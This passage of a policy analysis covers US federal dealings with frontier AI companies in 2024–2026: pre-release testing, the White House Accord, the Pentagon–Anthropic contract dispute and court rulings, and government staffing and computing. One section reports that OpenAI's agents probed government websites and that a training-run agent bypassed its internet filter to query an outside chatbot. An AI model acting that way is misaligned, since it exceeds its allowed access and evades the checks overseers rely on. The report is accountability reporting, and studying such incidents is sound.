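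OpenAI had some reason to cooperate even without pressure. A source told Axios that it was already working with the administration on the release when a Commerce Department export directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After the directive, though, no company could be sure what would happen if it refused to cooperate.

The next dispute concerned Gold Eagle, a programme that began as a cybersecurity measure. In section 2 of the June order, Trump had told the Treasury and other agencies to create a clearinghouse where companies could pool information about software flaws, check that the flaws were real, and distribute repairs. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking flaws, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 July. The announcement contains nothing about approving who may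 use a model.

Three days later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the government, not the companies, would now decide who got early access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* explains that each company had previously chosen the partners for its own cyber model, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was "voluntary". Quartz (2026) also summarised the report, but it relied on CNBC's sources and so does not independently confirm it.

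The published documents do not support the claim that Gold Eagle has this power. K&L Gates, a law firm, treats the clearinghouse as separate from the access framework in section 3 of the order. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the announcement did not identify the participants or the AI developers that would supply models. CNBC's sources may have confused Gold Eagle, which had just been in the news, with the section 3 framework, in which companies and officials are supposed to choose trusted partners together.

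The denial also covers less than it seems to, because a government can approve the list of early users without approving the release itself. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but that makes little practical difference if the companies believe officials can keep a customer off the list. Altman's memo suggests that at least one company believed this in June.

Even some allies of the administration were unhappy. When Moonshot AI released a strong new model, Kimi K3, on the day of CNBC's report, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He feared that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, would be waiting for permission. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, had told Axios in June that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

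### OpenAI's agents on government websites

In late September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own, had probed US government websites over the summer. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models hours later. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions.

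The public therefore learned what had happened on the government's sites from the company responsible. Trump's June order did not require OpenAI to tell the affected agencies. An agency may notice strange traffic in its records, but without the developer's help it would struggle to tell an AI agent acting outside its instructions from the many other automated programs that visit government websites every day.

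Early access would probably not have revealed the problem either. Reviewers under the June framework see a nearly finished model, for up to 30 days, in a closed environment. They look for what a hacker could do with it and do not monitor the company's own agents. Biden's reporting duty was more likely to reveal the problem, because it covered ongoing training and the security around it. But it did not specifically require companies to report incidents, so this one might have gone unreported too.

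Some state laws require AI developers to report incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. The definition mainly covers events that cause death or injury, or that show a substantially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent looking around a federal website might not qualify, and any report would go to the state office rather than to the agency that owned the site.

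### The White House Accord

On 29 September, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the controls worked. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

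None of the four commitments involves reporting anything to the government. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also provides no common auditor or single testing method. If an OpenAI agent probed a federal website again, the company could keep every promise in the accord without telling the agency that runs the site.

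The National Law Review likens this to the audits that banks and listed companies already undergo, but those audits come with safeguards that are missing here. A listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion along with its accounts, so investors and regulators can see some of the results. In 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress also created a board to inspect the audit firms themselves.

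Still, the accord covers parts of a company's work that the June framework does not. It applies to training as well as finished models, and it specifically mentions unintended access to other people's systems. A good auditor who spent months inside a company might learn far more than an official who had a model for 30 days.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for its controls,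 and would aim to have held a first board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies also agreed to announce how they would put the controls in place. But the White House statement, as Reuters reported it, included no promise that the government would receive an auditor's findings.

### The arguments over voluntary access

People who favour voluntary access argue that testers learn more from a willing company. A law can make a developer hand over a model, but it cannot easily make the engineers explain its quirks, supply a version without safeguards, or answer questions late at night before a launch. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is good evidence for this. As Probasco observed, each side also knows things the other doesn't.

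Voluntary schemes are also quick to set up and revise. Trump's officials were showing companies a framework about two months after he signed the order, and an agency can revise an agreement as soon as its tests go out of date. Congress, by contrast, had passed no general law on frontier models in the three years after the 2023 commitments.

The argument about trade secrets is weaker. Companies worry that government offices will leak their methods to competitors, so Trump's order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. But a compulsory scheme can have such rules too. The DPA already makes it a crime for officials to disclose information that a company gave them in confidence under the Act, unless the president decides that national defence requires disclosure.

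The obvious objection to voluntary access is that a company can refuse. It can also agree but hand over a model too late for testing to matter, or leave the agreement when a competitor is about to overtake it. The companies most willing to cooperate may well be the ones that least need watching. If the testers find something alarming, they can only recommend a remedy.

Other critics think the arrangement gives officials too much power. The lawyers on Mondaq warn that taking part may become "de facto mandatory", because a company that refuses could attract security investigations and bad publicity. The Center for American Progress sees the GPT-5.6 release as evidence of a licensing system that nobody voted for. A licensing law would normally state what a company must prove, how long officials can take, and how to appeal a refusal. OpenAI had none of these protections in June when the administration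 asked it to hold back its model.

The two objections are compatible, because both stem from the lack of a statute. Without one, officials cannot insist on seeing a model or hearing about an incident, and a company under pressure has no rules to cite. The companies that signed the accord seem to have anticipated this, writing that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though under those steps the auditors would still report to the boards.

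## How did the government buy private AI, and who set the terms of its use?

Officials could learn about a model by testing it, but they had to buy it to use it. Sullivan thought the government bought AI too slowly. In his October 2024 speech, he warned that the country could have "the best team" and still lose because it had not put it on the field. A rival with weaker models might get them to its soldiers and spies sooner. Biden therefore included instructions for buying AI in his memorandum. He did not address what would happen if a supplier objected to how the government used its product, an issue the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over in 2026.

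### Making AI easier to buy

In section 4.1, Biden gave the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Within 210 days, the group was to recommend changes in the government's main purchasing rules to the council that maintains them.

Biden wanted agencies to buy AI faster without dropping safety checks, and to use objective measures of whether a system was safe and trustworthy. He also wanted simpler procedures so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, because young AI companies usually have none of the many staff that established defence contractors employ mainly to handle federal bids and accounting rules. When choosing between bids, agencies were to prioritise technical ability and favour products that worked with other companies' systems.

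Agencies were also to share AI wherever possible. Biden's reason, given in section 1(g), was that as AI became more general, a shared system might do many jobs better than the "individual bespoke tools" each office had bought for itself. Sharing saves money, but it also means one supplier's conditions can affect many agencies at once.

The working group's recommendations were due on 22 May 2025, four months after Biden left office. By then Trump had ordered a full rewrite of the purchasing rules, and the Pentagon was about to buy frontier AI through an existing, quicker route.

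### The government's limits on itself

On the day of the memorandum, the White House also published a framework that restricted how agencies could use AI in national security. It prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

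The framework allowed other "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time by their faces for a military or police operation, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency first had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and train and supervise its operators. The agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these safeguards.

These rules did not ban mass surveillance as such. An agency that bought the phone-location records of millions of Americans and had an AI model search them for smugglers would not be tracking anyone *solely* for exercising a right. The government also did not ban autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many of them, and requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

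Officials had set all these limits for themselves, and later officials could change them. A supplier that wanted a firmer guarantee had to put it in the contract.

### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for combat and office work. The next month it made agreements worth up to the same amount with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes Anthropic's as a "prototype contract". Prototype agreements are exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules, so they suit companies new to government.

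The office wanted the companies to build AI agents that could carry out multi-step tasks in areas from military planning to administration. The $200 million was the maximum payment, and the Pentagon has published little about what the prototypes achieved. In December 2025 the department also opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for everyday work, starting with Google's Gemini. Anthropic offered Claude to civilian agencies for a symbolic $1.

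Anthropic had a head start in classified work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

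Anthropic's conditions for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it had no technical way to enforce these conditions and relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

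### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title had changed from secretary of defense to secretary of war, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

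Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

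In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated "without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, accepting Anthropic's clauses against these uses would have restricted the department little in practice. But officials would still have had to argue with a supplier about what counted as "mass" surveillance or a "fully" autonomous weapon, possibly in the middle of an operation.

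Michael had some reason to worry about this. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Press reports linked the remark to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

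When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

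Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The following afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went much further, writing that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and had invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

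Agencies began cutting Claude off within hours. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for dangerous nuclear questions, issued stop-work orders to the company. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

### One company, two designations

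Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | The 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
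| What does it protect? | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of government information technology |
| Which court heard the case? | The federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| What did it decide? | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

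On 26 March Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier instead of using Claude. The designation under the 2018 law still stood, as the Pentagon maintained, because only the D.C. Circuit could review it.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States was then fighting Iran. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly, and heard arguments on 19 May.

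### The California judgment

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, after the government had produced its evidence. Nearly all of its case against Anthropic was in a four-page memorandum that Michael had written on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model it had delivered. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using.

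The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's loss of "trust" in it.

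She ruled that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in the 2010 law and its own regulations. It had not told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the announcements.

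Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had complained of its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also pointed to the friendly email of 4 March and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, both of which were unlikely if officials truly feared sabotage.

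According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the judge cancelled the designation under the 2010 law, Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's instruction. She made her injunction permanent and refused to delay it, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude. The government had 60 days to appeal, and National Law Review's October article *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that court.

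### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that this training "manipulates" the product within the meaning of the 2018 law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in their view the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

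This let the judges disagree with Lin about the result without rejecting her reading of the 2010 law. An "adversary" who "subverts" a system is plainly hostile, but "any person" can manipulate one for good reasons. The judges also accepted that the Pentagon could stop dealing with Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing every system that used Claude, and that it could act first and hear the company's objections later.

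Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covered only deceptive or subversive acts, because it followed the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked. The article gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill. Such a company might also count as a risk because it could "deny" the government access.

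Henderson seems to have the stronger argument. Nearly every software supplier decides what its product will and won't do, and it is hard to believe that Congress wanted to make them all potential security risks in 2018. But the majority could fairly reply that Congress could have followed the 2010 law and instead chose broader words.

The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. He noted that the Pentagon had put up with Amodei's public arguments about AI safety for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published more of them. The timing of the threat supports Katsas, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract clause, though newspapers had been covering the quarrel since January. But a disagreement over a clause does not explain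 why Hegseth forbade contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, or why Michael listed the company's dealings with the press as a security problem. The Pentagon may well have had a real grievance about the contract and also wanted to punish Anthropic for making the dispute public.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against government contractors in general (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing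 Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In the meantime contractors may not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, but they can use it elsewhere. It is not always clear which uses are banned. For example, nobody has settled whether using accounting software with Claude inside it counts as part of performing a defence contract. Some companies may stop using Claude altogether to be safe.

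### Who should decide?

The best argument for the Pentagon is about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of surveillance and war, and courts can enforce many of them, but nobody elected Amodei. If he can rule out a lawful use of Claude, other chief executives can rule out different uses of their own models, and a commander who relies on several companies' products would have to remember which company objects to which use. A future supplier might also refuse for worse reasons than Anthropic's. It might refuse to help defend a country where it hoped to do business.

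Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the practical version of this argument after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company could criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. An officer planning a mission needs to know beforehand that the software will work.

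Anthropic's best reply is that it never claimed authority over military decisions. It offered a product on stated terms, which the Pentagon had accepted for two years, and it was willing to leave. Commercial software normally comes with a licence that limits its use, and under federal purchasing rules agencies should generally accept the customary licence if it is lawful and meets their needs. The Pentagon could decide that Anthropic's licence did not meet its needs and buy something else. It had done much the same in 2018, when Google's employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and other companies took over the work. The government did not call Google a security risk.

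A supplier also knows things about its product that the buyer does not. If an aircraft maker warns that a wing may fail above a certain speed, the air force does not treat the warning as a challenge to civilian control. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind, because he thought Claude would make mistakes. His case against mass surveillance relied only partly on knowledge of the product. He also thought the law had fallen behind the technology, and a company has no special standing to decide that. But it has a right to say so in public, so Lin's ruling on speech matters even to people who think the Pentagon should have set the terms.

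Neither position justifies everything its side did. Elected officials can insist on a contract clause without ruining a company that rejects it. If Michael described it accurately, Anthropic's suggestion that the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception would have given the company a role in live military decisions, however good its intentions.

### How rival companies responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses but said the contract barred using its models for domestic mass surveillance, or to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models from the cloud, keep its safeguards and involve security-cleared employees. It said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they then stood, so that a later administration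 could not loosen the limits by changing them.

Critics pointed out that much of this only repeated existing law. Within days Altman admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

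The companies had more in common than the quarrel suggested. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's written limits on the same two subjects, so it was apparently willing to discuss them with a supplier that also accepted its general principle. Altman publicly opposed Anthropic's designation. A few days earlier, xAI had agreed to all lawful uses for classified work without a similar public dispute.

Some of the rivals' employees went further than their employers. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. Four technology trade associations, including the CCIA, which counts Google among its members, also filed in support of Anthropic. After Anthropic lost in September, the CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the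 Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had left contractors more uncertain. The rivals could gain from Anthropic's lost business, but the government could use the same law against them.

### What buying did not give the government

The dispute gives some support to the officials' claim that the government, by default, lacked an understanding of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's finding that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". The Pentagon had been using Claude for well over a year and its staff helped test each new version, so somebody in the department must have known that Anthropic could not switch off a delivered model. Michael either did not ask them or did not use the answer. Funding Claude's development would not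 have corrected the misunderstanding, but following the regulation and asking the intelligence under secretary might have.

Their claim that the government also lacked influence needs more qualification. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and the company could afford to lose it. By September its reported valuation had passed $900 billion. The Pentagon therefore had little influence over Anthropic as a customer, but it had far more as part of the government because it could frighten the company's other customers. Over a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company expected the full set of measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it still did not change its terms.

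Competition helped the Pentagon more than coercion did, since OpenAI and xAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. But the clause gives the Pentagon permission to use a model, not control over how the model behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about biological weapons. The refusals came from the model's safeguards rather than any contract term, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A government that buys a commercial model, rather than specifying its own, mostly gets the behaviour that the company trained into it.

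Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could in principle designate any of them, including those that accepted all lawful uses. That gives officials a powerful threat but does not let them write the specification. The threat may also discourage companies from selling to the military or from being frank about what their models will not do.

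The officials were right that the government needed a new relationship with the companies. Hegseth had to use laws meant to prevent sabotage in a dispute over contract terms. A contract was also a weak way to protect Americans from surveillance, because Anthropic's prohibition covered only Claude, and the Pentagon could buy another model. An act of Congress on surveillance or autonomous weapons would apply to every model the military used, and no company would have to set those limits itself.

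## Did the government have the people, computers and money it needed?

At the end of 2024 the government owned a supercomputer that could have trained a good language model, but it had few people who knew how to train one. It was also short of staff and money for the cheaper job of checking the models that companies built. Three months before leaving office, Biden ordered agencies to recruit, train and build, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations" (section 8(b)). Congress provided little money.

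### People

Biden started a hiring drive in his October 2023 executive order. Agencies got faster ways to recruit specialists, and a year later the White House counted more than 250 people hired through what it called the AI Talent Surge. They were spread across the government, and many worked on everyday uses of AI, such as speeding up permits, rather than on frontier models.

In section 4.1 of the memorandum, Biden acknowledged a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government". He told the security agencies to work out which pay rules, security checks and organisational habits kept experts away, and to change what they lawfully could. His suggestions included faster clearances, and scholarships for students who agreed to work for the government after graduating. Agencies had 120 days to identify training for their existing staff. CSIS credited him with choosing the right problems, but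 noted that agencies had struggled with the same reforms before.

Pay was the most obvious obstacle to hiring. In 2024 the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $191,900, and an experienced researcher at a leading AI company could earn several times that, much of it in shares. At the extreme, Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The government could offer unusual problems and access to secrets, but a Top Secret clearance often took more than six months, and candidates with other offers might not wait.

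The faster visas Biden wanted for foreign AI experts helped companies and universities far more than federal agencies, because most federal jobs, and practically all those that need a security clearance, are open only to citizens.

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce sharply. It dismissed many employees who were still on probation, because they had the least legal protection, and people who had joined in a recent hiring drive were especially likely to lose their jobs. In March it closed 18F, a team of software specialists who helped other agencies build and buy technology. In December, Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, announced Tech Force, a program to replace some of the lost skills by hiring about 1,000 technologists for two years each, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

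Some officials left government for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic, which had signed a testing agreement with AISI while she ran it. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's NSC staff, also joined Anthropic. Others moved from industry into government. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* records that Emil Michael was Uber's chief business officer before he joined the Pentagon. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer at the time.

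People who have worked at an AI company know what records it keeps and which questions its engineers would rather avoid, which an agency can hardly learn from published papers. But they may favour a former or future employer. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. It does not cover officials who merely hope for an offer later. Nothing suggests that Kelly or Chhabra favoured Anthropic while in office, but testers who expect to work for the companies they test have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

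### Computers

The Energy Department's national laboratories own some of the world's most powerful scientific computers. The fastest is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, which topped the international ranking in November 2024. That ranking uses very precise arithmetic, while AI developers use a rougher and faster kind, so a fair comparison with a private cluster has to convert one into the other. Multiplying the number of chips by their makers' top speed for the arithmetic used in AI training gives these approximate figures:

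| | El Capitan | Colossus, as of early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Energy Department | xAI |
| AI chips | 44,500 | 200,000 |
| Top speed, in operations a second | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Power | 30 megawatts | 300 megawatts |
| Main job | Simulating nuclear weapons | Training xAI's Grok models |

The government's best computer was just over a fifth as fast as one company's cluster. On these figures, it would also have been below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second at which Biden had required private owners to report their computers.

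Still, El Capitan could have done the computation used to train GPT-4o in about a month, running at a third of its top speed, if the weapons scientists had given it up for that long. The government would also have needed the training data, the software and a team with OpenAI's experience, which were harder to find than the chips. Private clusters have grown a great deal since then.

Biden told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to "consider the applicability of large-scale AI" whenever they planned or renovated a computing centre and, where appropriate, to build facilities capable of "harnessing" frontier AI. He did not ask for a government-built rival to GPT-4o. An agency could use frontier AI with a modest machine and a licensed model, because answering questions with a trained model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it. Sullivan wanted agencies to share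 computers to keep costs down. Biden also gave the Energy Department 180 days to begin a pilot project on training and running large models using computers and data in several places.

The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that lends computing power to academics, depended partly on donations from the companies it was meant to counterbalance. Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. A federal task force had estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2024, CSET questioned whether the scheme would get any new computers. The scheme continued after the change of president, but the National Science Foundation offered at most $35 million when it invited bids for a permanent operating centre in September 2025.

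The Energy Department has been more ambitious. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it planned to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In theory, it would be slightly faster than Colossus was in early 2025. The next month Trump started the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the laboratories' computers and data so that researchers can use AI for science.

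The department also made a deal with the chip maker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. AMD and its partners would supply the equipment and capital, and the laboratory would house the machines. The government would get large computers without waiting for Congress to pay the full price, but it would have to share the computing time with its suppliers.

### Money for the testers

Biden's memorandum gave AISI full or partial responsibility for eight tasks with deadlines in the following year, by CSET's count. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, warned that the office "lacks significant funding and staff". It would need scientists who could test frontier models and people who could negotiate with the NSA and other agencies over how to divide the work.

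In March 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on AISI. Biden asked for about $48 million more for AISI and related work in 2025, but Congress extended the old budget instead of passing a new one.

By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million (roughly $85 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff, in an economy about an eighth the size of America's. It advertised research jobs at up to £145,000, about the same as the top of the American federal pay scale, so higher pay cannot explain its success in hiring. It had the prime minister's personal backing from the start and could recruit quickly from outside the civil service. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

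The British institute also publishes findings about the whole field. Its December 2025 report, based on tests of more than 30 models, found that the share of apprentice-level hacking tasks models could complete had risen from about a tenth in early 2024 to about half. Ministers can see from this how fast a danger is growing, which they could not learn from a test of a single model. CAISI has also published evaluations.

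But the British institute has no legal power to demand an unreleased model. It relies on the companies' consent, as CAISI does, and most of those companies are outside Britain.

Sullivan had also complained that Congress had not funded the science half of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Congress had only authorised the spending, which sets a target but provides no money. The gap remained after he left. For 2025, the Act set a target of $16.7 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds public research on AI, and the foundation got about $9.1 billion. For 2026, Congress rejected most of the deep cut that Trump had requested and provided $8.75 billion, slightly less than half of that year's target.

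### What became of the memorandum's orders?

Only two of the deadlines in the memorandum's published text fell while Biden was president. The defence and intelligence agencies had to form their working group on buying AI by 23 November 2024, and the chief AI officers of the main security agencies had to form a coordination group by 8 December. Trump's officials inherited everything else. They did not cancel the memorandum but had little reason to prioritise it.

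The government did complete at least one of the important tasks. AISI had until 22 April 2025 to test two frontier models before their release. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the full version came out in December 2024 and, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February 2025. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not count, strictly speaking, because it was already on sale when Biden signed the memorandum.

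AISI also had until 22 April to issue guidance for developers on measuring and reducing dangerous abilities. It published a second draft in January 2025 and asked for comments by mid-March, but had no final version by the deadline.

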